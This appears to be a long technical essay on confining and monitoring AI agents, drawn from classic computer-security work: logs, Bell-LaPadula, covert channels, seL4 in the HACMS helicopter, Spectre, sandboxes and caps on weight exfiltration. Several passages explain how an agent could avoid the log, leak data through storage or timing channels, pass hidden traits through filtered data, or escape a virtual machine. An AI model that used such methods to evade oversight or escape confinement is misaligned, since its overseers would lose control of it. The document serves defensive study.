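An agent has several ways to act without leaving a full record at the gateway:

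- It can run a program. The gateway may record only that the program ran, and not the files it opened or the computers it contacted.
- It can use a credential it found elsewhere to contact a service directly.
- It can pass messages through infrastructure it shares with other agents, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.
- It can plan without writing anything down, since the calculations inside a model do not appear in a log of its requests.

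Certificate Transparency addresses missing entries by having browsers refuse unlogged certificates. A company could copy this by having each database or payment system refuse any request that lacks a signed receipt from the log. An agent with a stolen password would still need a receipt, and getting one would create a log entry. This covers only services that check receipts, and it does nothing about unwritten plans. The company should also tie each receipt to the exact request, as Jing did with approvals.

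Even a complete log may not reveal a harmful act. Suppose a maintenance agent gives a contractor's account access to a customer database. The log correctly shows that an authorised agent made a permitted request at 14:05. The request could be routine maintenance or the first step in a theft, depending on the agent's motive and what happens next. If the log includes a reason, the agent supplied it. A more capable agent cannot alter the entry any more easily, but it can choose actions that look ordinary or spread one harmful task over hundreds of entries that each look fine.

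Companies can use another AI model to read the log, but rare events are hard to find this way. Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Cloudflare's staff fell behind on certificate alerts that covered only their own company's names.

It may work better to send each entry to someone who knows whether it should exist, as a domain owner does for a certificate. An employee can say whether they asked an agent to open their mailbox, and a supplier can say whether it changed its bank details. The question has to reach that person by a route the agent does not control. For many of an agent's actions, though, no such person exists. If an agent changes an obscure server setting, perhaps nobody remembers what the setting was for.

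## Classified computer systems and the limits of compartments

Certificate Transparency lets everyone read everything, whereas military and intelligence agencies need to keep most of their staff from reading most of their files. Under their traditional need-to-know rule, a person may see classified information only if their official duties require it, whatever their rank.

In the United States, a reader needs a clearance at least as high as the file's classification, which may be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The most sensitive files also carry codewords, and the reader must hold every codeword on the file. Files with the same codewords form a compartment.

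Computers made it awkward to keep classification levels separate. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force, described having to log off from a Confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. Putting both levels on one machine would save the walk, but the machine would then have to control access to the Secret data, as the guard had done.

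### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973 two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, began to turn the paper rules into mathematics. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave precise definitions of "security" and "compromise" for a general model of a computer, and their later work completed the model that now carries their names. The system labels every file and every running program with a level and a set of codewords, then enforces two rules:

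- No reading up. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's and the program holds all the file's codewords.
- No writing down. A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's and the file carries all the program's codewords.

Suppose a program is running at Secret with the codeword Crypto.

| File's label | May read | May write |
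|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Yes | No |
| Secret, Crypto | Yes | Yes |
| Secret, Nuclear | No | No |
| Secret, Crypto and Nuclear | No | Yes |
| Top Secret, Crypto | No | Yes |

The ban on writing down looks odd at first, since an officer with a Secret clearance often has good reason to write an unclassified memo. It exists because of Trojan horses, which are useful-looking programs with a hidden purpose. Suppose a clerk without a clearance writes a handy program for sorting files, and the officer runs it. The program now has the officer's access, so it can read Secret files without breaking the first rule. If it tries to copy them into a folder the clerk can open, the second rule stops it. (The officer can still write the memo by logging in at the lower level.)

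Neither rule requires any judgement about motives, because the computer only compares two labels.

The rules protect much less against the officer. As *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, a malicious user with a high clearance does not need secret signalling to compromise the data. The user can read a document and tell someone outside what it says. The model therefore works best when the insider is a program, which can communicate only through the computer.

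Even for programs, the model has gaps. An analyst who edits a Top Secret report down to a Secret version needs software that is allowed to break the second rule, and that software becomes part of the trusted base. Labels can also change. The computer scientist John McLean imagined a system in which any user could have the administrator temporarily relabel a file as unclassified. Every read and write would obey both rules, but the system would protect nothing. Bell replied that the model did not allow relabelling, and McLean answered that it did not forbid it. Later versions added a rule about when labels may change.

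### Lampson's confinement problem

Bell and LaPadula's rules govern files and other things that the designers thought to label. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked whether a system could block every route by which a program could leak data. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The service needs the data to do its job but might pass it to the program's owner. A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who received wrong answers would have them as evidence.

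Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file or sending the owner a message. Others are harder to spot:

- The bill. The owner has to see what the customer owes, and the service can encode a few bits in the amount.
- A file lock. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program is using. The service can hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, while the owner's program keeps trying to open it.
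- The load on the machine. The service can compute heavily to signal 1 and pause to signal 0. The owner's program notices how fast its own work is going.

The lock and the load are both covert channels. The lock is what engineers now call a storage channel, in which one program changes something that another can observe. The load is a timing channel, in which one program affects how quickly the system responds to another.

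Timing channels are noisy because other programs also slow the machine down, but noise alone does not close them. Suppose the owner's program reads each signal correctly only 60% of the time. If the service repeats every bit 101 times and the owner's program takes the majority, it will get each bit right about 98% of the time. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get the message through reliably as long as the service has some effect on the system, however small.

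Lampson's safest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical because even asking the operating system for input can leak information. His alternative was to let the customer decide in advance what outsiders will observe. The customer might specify that the job will appear to take ten minutes and cost £5, and the operating system would pad a one-minute job to ten minutes.

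According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded two years later that a system could close the storage channels and control the bill with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the timing channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that advanced only with its own activity, but the people using the programs could still measure real time with their watches.

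### Leaks measured in bits per second

Lampson had mentioned a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels could carry. The US Department of Defense took this approach in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds, none of which depends on what the secret is. A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second counts as high-bandwidth, and a system that holds data at several security levels should not contain one. Many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print. A channel below one bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able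 to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

A 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds to leak at one bit per second. A ten-megabyte file contains 80 million bits.

| Rate of leak | 256-bit key | 10-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 25 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 9 days |

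A compartment with an "acceptable" leak therefore protects a large archive quite well but barely protects a key. An organisation can replace a key every few minutes, but it can't replace an informant's name. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems whose security fails after a small, fixed leak from those whose security fails only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate.

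Even a channel whose capacity is zero can leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, gave an example from the US Naval Research Laboratory in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The first n bits take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 units, so the average rate is

n / (2<sup>n</sup> − 1) bits per unit of time.

This approaches zero as n grows. Capacity is a long-run average, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers also state how long a message they are worried about, how quickly it might leak and how accurately it would have to arrive.

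They also showed how expensive it can be to add noise. In one of their examples, a database keeps copies at several security levels, and a change to the lowest copy goes through only if every higher copy accepts it. A Trojan horse at a high level can send a 1 by rejecting the change and a 0 by accepting it. To blur the signal, the designers could make the copies reject changes at random. With 13 other users voting at higher levels, a random rejection rate of 10% each would reduce the channel's capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But an honest user, on a system with no Trojan horse, would then need an average of

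1 / 0.9<sup>15</sup> ≈ 4.9 attempts

to make a change. (The exponent is 15 because the two users who might have been conspiring now reject changes at random too.) A rejection rate of 20% would reduce the capacity to about 0.03 bits, but an honest change would take 28 attempts.

### One-way links

Hardware offers a more reliable way to stop leaks between two machines. A data diode is a link that physically carries information in one direction only. A common version is an optical fibre with a light source at the low-security end and a detector at the high-security end. A program on the high side, however sophisticated, cannot send anything back along the fibre because that end has no light source. The guarantee covers only that link, so information can still leak if the two machines share another cable or someone carries a memory stick from one to the other.

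The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a payroll system. A low-security computer records the hours each employee has worked, and a high-security computer reads them to calculate pay. At the end of the week, the low computer resets the hours to zero. Normally it would wait until the high computer confirmed that it had finished. Without confirmation, it might erase hours that the high computer has not read. It could keep old copies, but it would eventually run out of space and might delete an unread one.

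Allowing confirmations opens a timing channel, since a program on the high side can choose when to send each one. As a compromise, the Naval Research Laboratory placed a device called the pump between the two machines. The pump stores each message and confirms receipt to the low side itself, after a random delay based on the high side's recent response times. Because the delay follows an average, traffic still flows at a reasonable speed, but the high side has only a weak influence on the timing of any one confirmation. Moskowitz and Kang called the pump "quasi-secure" and doubted that anyone could remove every covert channel from a practical system.

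A company could use a one-way link to copy an AI agent's log to a machine the agent can't reach, so that even an agent in full control of its own computer could not alter the copy. One-way links are far less useful for confining the agent itself, because somebody has to read its answers.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Organisations usually filter whatever leaves a compartment instead, and let harmless material through. Experiments on AI models have shown that material that looks harmless can still carry hidden information.

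Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the permitted format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time, and the student chose it more than 60% of the time.

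Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

A toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. The model's output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's weights then change to a = 1 and b = 0, so its output on number tasks becomes 1. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match that output. Because both weights contribute equally to the error, standard training adjusts them equally and stops at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The student has acquired half the teacher's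 preference for owls without seeing any data about owls. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

This explanation depends on the shared starting point. A student that calculated numbers from b and a third weight would learn nothing about owls. In the experiments, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. A model also did not pick up the trait when it read the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them.

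Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and found that it depended on a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But Draganov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Phantom Transfer* that a modified version, using ordinary text instead of numbers, worked between different models and survived when another model paraphrased every example. A defender therefore can't rely on changing models or paraphrasing the data to prevent the effect.

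Filtering is hard because the data set can hold far more information than it takes to identify one animal. If each of the 10,000 answers contains ten three-digit numbers, and each number can carry about 10 bits, the data set can hold up to a million bits. Picking one animal out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. A filter that checks the format and removes suspicious numbers leaves nearly all of that capacity intact.

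The Bell-LaPadula rules would not help either, because they let information flow upwards, so a trusted model at a high level could learn from the output of an untrusted one below it. In 1975 Ken Biba reversed the rules to protect data from corruption instead of disclosure. Under his rules, a trusted program may not read less trusted data. Applied to AI training, this would mean never training a trusted model on the output of a less trusted one. The rule requires a reliable record of where the data came from, but nobody has to work out what might be hidden in the data. It would also be expensive, since AI companies rely heavily on text written by other models.

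### Side channels in a data centre

Physical equipment also leaks data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), published by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, surveys ways to get data out of a data centre without using its monitored cables. In its hypothetical scenario, one party to an international agreement on AI owns the data centre and another installs monitors on its fibre links. The owner may have hidden extra hardware inside the servers.

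Some of the channels are fast. Researchers have sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using radio signals from ordinary memory chips. Purpose-built ultrasound devices have sent more than 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel. A program with no special hardware has sent 1,000 bits per second along a power line by varying how hard the processor worked, a form of Lampson's load channel. Each method also needs a receiver at the other end.

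The defences rest on a formula from information theory. If a channel has a frequency range of B hertz, and the signal's power is S and the noise's power is N, it can carry at most

C = B × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N) bits per second.

With a frequency range of one billion hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, C is one billion bits per second. To reduce it to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI proposes metal enclosures and filters to weaken the signal and jammers to raise the noise. Sensors would monitor for unexpected signals. The cooling water would fall through open air into a tank to stop sound from travelling along it. Parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks.

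These figures come from three weeks of research, and the survey recommends that somebody build a prototype and try to defeat it. The design is also only partly structural. It relies on guards, on surprise inspections and on an owner who would lose a great deal if caught even once. Inspections are a matter of chance. If 5% of the racks contain hidden devices and inspectors take ten apart, the probability that they find at least one is

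1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%,

assuming that they never miss a device in a rack they open. At $4 million a rack, that could destroy $40 million of equipment. An AI system trying to leak its own data might not fear getting caught in the way a government would.

MIRI makes the problem manageable by tolerating a leak of several thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to leak, so the limit is useful against weight theft. But the ten-megabyte file would leak in under four and a half hours, and the 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second. This rate is 50 times the threshold above which the Orange Book classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high.

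### Keeping information out

If leaks are so hard to stop, it may be better to keep the confined program from learning anything dangerous. *Side-channels*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that this is much easier than stopping leaks. Somebody outside a computer can use a microphone, an antenna, an accurate clock or any other physical method to get its secrets, but a program inside has no such instruments for learning about the outside world. If the computer correctly carries out a fixed calculation, the result depends only on the calculation and its inputs, so the program can learn nothing from the temperature of the room or the people in it.

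The argument requires inputs that reveal nothing about the subjects the designers want to keep from the AI. The post's test is whether the same inputs would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and inhabitants. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself pass this test. The argument also requires a deterministic computer, one that always gives the same result for the same inputs. The sandbox therefore has to remove clocks, network access and sources of randomness, and it needs error-correcting memory.

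Commenters on the post mostly attacked the second condition. Flaws in real processors have let confined programs read data they should not see. The author replied that such attacks need timing information, which a deterministic sandbox would remove. One commenter suggested that a program might build a crude clock from a memory fault by counting the operations it took to flip a bit. Another pointed out that rounding errors can show how the machine divides up a sum, which gives hints about its design.

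Random memory errors seem less worrying. The author cited rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took 1 million to 3 million device-hours. Even the highest figures give

3,000,000 × 20 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.06 faults

over the whole training run, and a random fault would say almost nothing about the world. Systems that run blockchain contracts already enforce determinism, because every participant must get the same result. Training a large AI model involves thousands of processors working in parallel, which makes determinism harder, though the author thought it achievable with no noticeable loss of speed if a laboratory made the effort.

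The first condition is the bigger obstacle. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which describes human psychology, computer security and biology in detail. Removing every explicit mention of a subject would still leave clues to it, and subliminal learning shows that data can carry information that no reader would notice. An AI agent also constantly receives new information through the emails, web pages and files it needs for its work.

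A system that met both conditions could still influence people through its answers, as the post acknowledges, though it would know very little about them. It would also be of limited use. It might prove theorems or play Go, but a model meant to help develop a medicine has to know some biology.

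## A helicopter with a proven kernel and hardware-enforced isolation

A compartment inside a computer is only as strong as the software and hardware that enforce it, and operating systems have always had flaws. Between 2012 and 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which paid researchers to build vehicles whose most critical software came with mathematical proofs. In the programme's best-known test, professional attackers could run any code they liked in one compartment of a helicopter's mission computer but could not escape that compartment.

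### How a processor keeps programs apart

The base-and-length register in Saltzer and Schroeder's example gives each program one block of memory. Modern processors divide memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and use page tables, which are more flexible. A program's page table lists the pages it may use, where each one is in physical memory, and whether the program may read, write or run the contents.

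Suppose a program asks for address 8,200. Since 8,200 = 2 × 4,096 + 8, this is 8 bytes into page 2, counting from page 0. If the table places page 2 in slot 57 of physical memory, the processor goes to

57 × 4,096 + 8 = 233,480.

If the table has no entry for page 2, the processor interrupts the program and runs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what to do. The processor looks up every address the program uses in that program's own table, so the program can't refer to memory that the table doesn't list.

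As with the register, only privileged code can change the table. The kernel runs at this higher privilege level and ordinary programs at a lower one. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. Many processors have a further level for a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, each in its own virtual machine.

The processor enforces whatever the tables contain. If a program exploits a flaw in the kernel to make it add the wrong entry, the hardware will give that program access to another program's memory. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and whatever part of it a machine uses runs at the higher level. A microkernel applies economy of mechanism by keeping only the functions that need the higher level. Drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs. seL4, the microkernel that HACMS used, has about 10,000 lines.

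### The attacks on the Little Bird

The Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes its two computers. The flight computer operates the controls, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux.

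DARPA hired a red team, a group that attacks a system at its owner's request. The team broke into the original helicopter software within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers, with help from the researchers, then put seL4 on the mission computer and divided the software into partitions. Fisher describes two of them in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. One contained all the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight computer. The other ran Linux and the camera software, which nobody had verified.

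At the end of the programme's second phase, the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt vehicles, with full access to the source code and design documents. It could not break in remotely. The researchers also gave the team root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition, to simulate a break-in through the camera software. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the team could wreck the camera software but could not leave the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation.

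On the programme's smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, a separate component held the encryption keys and checked that each command came from the ground station. Only this component could pass commands towards the flight computer. Linux could send it messages but could not read its memory, so an attacker who controlled Linux could not read the keys. On the helicopter, the worst an attacker in the camera partition could do was send false data to the mission software, which therefore had to check whatever it received.

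The final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). This time the attacks happened in flight, with two test pilots aboard according to DARPA's *HACMS*. In one attack, which imitated a disloyal maintenance worker, a device in a USB socket injected a virus into the mission computer. In the other, which imitated a compromised supplier, hidden code in the camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Neither attack affected the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. The partitions contained both attacks without anyone having to recognise the virus or the altered camera software.

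### What the seL4 proof covers

Testing can show that a program works on the inputs the testers tried. A function meant to return the larger of two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible input pairs, so a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A proof can cover every pair by showing that the function returns the right answer in three cases: the first number is larger, the second is larger, or they are equal.

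The seL4 proof does this for a whole kernel, in three parts.

The central part of the proof is functional correctness. The researchers wrote a specification that describes mathematically how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. The proof rules out common faults such as writing past the end of a memory buffer, because the specification does not allow the resulting behaviour.

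A specification can itself describe an insecure system, so further proofs show that this one keeps partitions apart. In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted actions. The kernel stores the tokens, so a program cannot forge one. Given a suitable initial set of capabilities, Klein and colleagues list three guarantees:

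- Authority confinement: no program ever gains more authority than the initial policy allows.
- Integrity: no program can change data that the policy does not let it change.
- Confidentiality: no program can learn about another without permission. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel as well as ordinary reads.

If the policy lets program A send messages to program B and do nothing else to it, A can change only its own data, B's message buffer and a record of whether B is waiting. The proof covers anything A does, including any sequence of system calls, and does not depend on who wrote A or how clever they were.

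The last part connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. Compilers can introduce errors, and this proof removes the need to trust the compiler.

The effort was large for such a small program. Fisher and colleagues give these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kernel | About 10,000 lines of C |
| Proof of correctness | About 480,000 lines |
| Design and programming | 2 person-years |
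| Proof | 11 person-years |
| Research on the proof tools | 9 person-years |

The proof has 48 lines for each line of code. The verified kernel was not much slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to handle a standard test message instead of 206.

### What the proof assumes

All of this depends on conditions that the proof does not establish:

- Hardware. HACMS assumed that the processor worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the vehicle's electronics.
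- Start-up code. The first program to run after the kernel starts hands out the initial capabilities. The researchers had proved a detailed model of this program correct, but not yet the code itself.
- Timing. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, so a program could still signal by varying its load on the machine, as in Lampson's example.
- The type of processor. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the full chain of proofs covered only the ARMv7 design. For a version with hardware support for virtual machines, it covered only functional correctness.

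The last condition matters for the helicopter because its original mission computer had an Intel-style x86 processor. If the rebuilt one did too, the full proof did not cover the kernel that flew. The red team's failure is still good evidence about that kernel, but it comes from testing, so it has the weakness that Anderson identified.

A flaw in a proved system is likely to be in a part the proof does not cover. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found none of the mid-translation errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

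The HACMS vehicles also had vulnerabilities. DARPA says the helicopter has never been successfully hacked since the programme. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report from Draper Laboratory, credits the vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many attacks but adds that some vulnerabilities remained. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded. Others arose because engineers misunderstood what a tool guaranteed. The most instructive were errors in specifications. One aircraft left the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and a ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly.

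These findings are consistent with the result about partitions, because the attacks bypassed the isolation rather than breaking it. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no "security isolation compromises" in the verified components it assessed in the final phase.

The designers assumed that an authorised operator may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. The kernel could confine a virus planted by a disloyal mechanic, but it could not stop a disloyal operator or someone with the operator's credentials.

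### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited the hardware assumption. Fetching data from main memory is slow, so processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Processors also keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache.

Meltdown combined these two features:

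1. A program tries to read a secret value in the kernel's memory, which it has no permission to read.
2. Before the refusal takes effect, the processor uses the secret value in the program's next instructions. These load a location in the program's own memory that depends on the value.
3. The processor refuses the read and discards the value, but the loaded location stays in the cache.
4. The program times how long its own locations take to read. The fastest one reveals the value.

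Spectre misleads the processor's guesses so that another program works ahead on its own secrets and leaves similar traces.

The page tables were correct throughout, and the processor never delivered the forbidden value to the program. The value leaked through a timing channel that the rules did not cover. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2019) write in *Isolation and Beyond* that the attacks could bypass the basic barrier between programs and the kernel on every widely used type of processor, and had been able to for decades. They conclude that software designers should treat hardware isolation as fallible. The seL4 proof had never covered timing, so it remained valid but gave no assurance against such attacks.

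In 2019, the seL4 group and other researchers published a defense called time protection. It has the kernel divide anything that affects speed, as well as memory. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the large caches. When it switches between partitions, it clears the smaller caches and the records that the processor uses for guessing. The time this clearing takes can depend on how much data the previous program changed. If it ranges from, say, 20 to 50 microseconds, the kernel always waits until 50 microseconds have passed, much as Lampson proposed padding a one-minute job to ten minutes.

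Time protection would be structural, because it does not require the kernel to detect an attack. However, the kernel must be able to divide or clear every processor component that retains traces of past activity. The group found that existing processors did not fully allow this and called on manufacturers to add the missing functions.

Programs can also protect their secrets by behaving the same way whatever those secrets are. In one of Hunt and colleagues' examples, a program sends an encrypted 8-kilobyte message every 5 milliseconds, padding it when there is too little data. An observer learns nothing from the size or timing, but the program uses 1.6 megabytes per second even when it has nothing to send. Hiding which memory locations a program reads adds more overhead. One system that did this with purpose-built hardware slowed programs by a factor of 14.7.

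### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a region of memory that the processor keeps closed even to the operating system, so a customer can run a program on a computer whose owner they do not trust. The processor also issues a certificate that identifies the code the enclave started with.

The operating system still manages the enclave's memory, which can leak information. Hunt and colleagues describe an attack on Intel's enclaves in which the operating system makes pages unavailable and records which ones the enclave tries to access. If the attacker knows the program's code, this pattern can be enough to reconstruct many kinds of data. In 2025 researchers also published physical attacks on enclaves from Intel and AMD, which an AI agent would need a person's help to carry out.

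An enclave could still help protect against an AI agent by holding the key that signs log entries. Even an agent with control of the operating system could not easily copy the key. Running the agent itself in an enclave would be less wise, because the enclave would hide the agent's activity from the people supervising it.

### The size of the trusted base

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which an AI agent repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from a minimal one. The test involved one model and one computer, and the two virtual machines differed in more than size. The paper also says the agent might have escaped from the minimal one with more time. Still, the result is what economy of mechanism would predict.

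A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose each 1,000 lines of a trusted base has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let a program out. For a base of 10,000 lines, the chance of at least one such flaw is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

If each thousand lines of code independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in a million lines is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. Defenders could once hope that nobody would find the flaw, but that hope is weaker against an agent that can search for a long time at low cost. A smaller code base is less likely to have a flaw, however good the attacker is at finding one.

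But the number of lines is only a rough guide to the risk. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that confine AI-written code. They counted the different kinds of system call each product made to the host kernel during a light task, and checked which of 14 kernel functions with a history of security flaws were reachable.

| Product | Type | Kinds of system call | Risky functions reachable |
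|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Minimal virtual machine | 5 | 12 of 14 |
| E2B | Minimal virtual machine | 13 | 7 of 14 |
| microsandbox | Minimal virtual machine | 22 | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 33 | 5 of 14 |
| Daytona | Container | 57 | 11 of 14 |

A container shares the host's kernel, whereas gVisor adds an intermediate program that handles many requests itself. Arrakis made the fewest kinds of call, yet it left the most risky functions reachable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a reachable function is not necessarily exploitable. They excluded attacks such as Spectre and declined to rank the products overall. Even a small trusted base needs repairs when someone finds a flaw in it, and they found that the default version of the virtual machine software in E2B's self-hosted product had not changed for 399 days.

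seL4 makes the base small in a different way. Linux needs supporting software to run in a virtual machine, and on many systems a flaw in that software exposes the host. On seL4 this software runs as an ordinary program inside the partition, so its failure brings down only its own copy of Linux. The approach is still in use. In a 2025 simulation, Collins Aerospace ran its existing software for coordinating several drones in a virtual machine on seL4, without modifying it.

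Klein and colleagues warn that moving a whole system into one virtual machine does not by itself make it more secure. The benefit comes from splitting the system up. If a company puts an AI agent, its passwords and the customer database in the same virtual machine, the boundary may protect the host computer, but it does not protect the passwords or the database from the agent.

The HACMS design probably suits an agent's tools better than the AI model behind them. The tools are mostly ordinary programs that can run in separate partitions. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which Hunt and colleagues describe as lacking a clear boundary between hardware and software. A new GPU version may move a hardware-enforced function into software that an attacker can bypass.

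### Whether AI can make proofs cheaper

AI could help defenders as well as attackers, because a model that is good at finding flaws may also be good at proving that there are none. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, proving 30 million lines of Linux would take

3,000 × 11 = 33,000 person-years.

If AI reduced the work by a factor of 100, verifying Linux would still take 330 person-years, while verifying another kernel the size of seL4 would take one person about 40 days. Linux may need even more, because Fisher and colleagues found that verifying existing code is harder than developing code and proof together. A small trusted base would therefore keep its advantage even if proofs took less work. Less work per proof would also make it more practical to verify the components around the kernel, such as drivers and network software, and to repeat the proof whenever the code changes.

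Proofs are also unusually safe to accept from an untrusted AI system. A comparatively simple program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it looks. The model's motives do not matter if the checker is sound and the model cannot tamper with it. This partly addresses Green's concern about checking what models produce.

The checker cannot verify that the specification describes what people want or that the assumptions about hardware are true. The ground vehicle's designers modelled its braking badly without intending to mislead anyone. A kernel's specification is long, and any page of it could contain a mistake. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, reading specifications will probably become the main human task.

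Someone other than the confined model should write the specification, or at least decide whether it is the right one, though people may be tempted to leave this to the model too. A model that wrote both the specification and the proof for its own sandbox could leave out one guarantee, and the checker would still accept the proof. Clark and Wilson's rule that people may not certify a procedure they also run would apply here.

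## Caps on data leaving the servers that hold AI models

Even a perfectly isolated AI model needs a channel for its answers, and stolen data can leave through it too. A rate limit on that channel protects a model's weights better than it protects most secrets, because the weights are so large. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes), which is enough space for more than 300 million pages of the model's answers at about three kilobytes a page.

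If a thief needs the whole list, the copying time is

time = size ÷ permitted rate.

| Permitted rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years |

The formula does not include the thief's skill, which matters only if the thief can shrink the file, raise the rate or find another exit. The cap therefore has to be somewhere the thief does not control. An administrator can change a cap set in software on the server that holds the weights, but nobody can exceed the capacity of a slow cable.

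The answers sent to each customer are small, but they add up to a lot of data across a large service. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages a day. At three kilobytes a page, a million such users receive 30 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte in 33 days. A company that serves the public cannot set its total cap below what its customers use, and a thief can try to hide stolen data within that amount.

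### From RAND's security levels to a physical limit

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels for AI developers. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Also in 2024, according to Brown and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting uploads from AI servers to the minimum that customers need.

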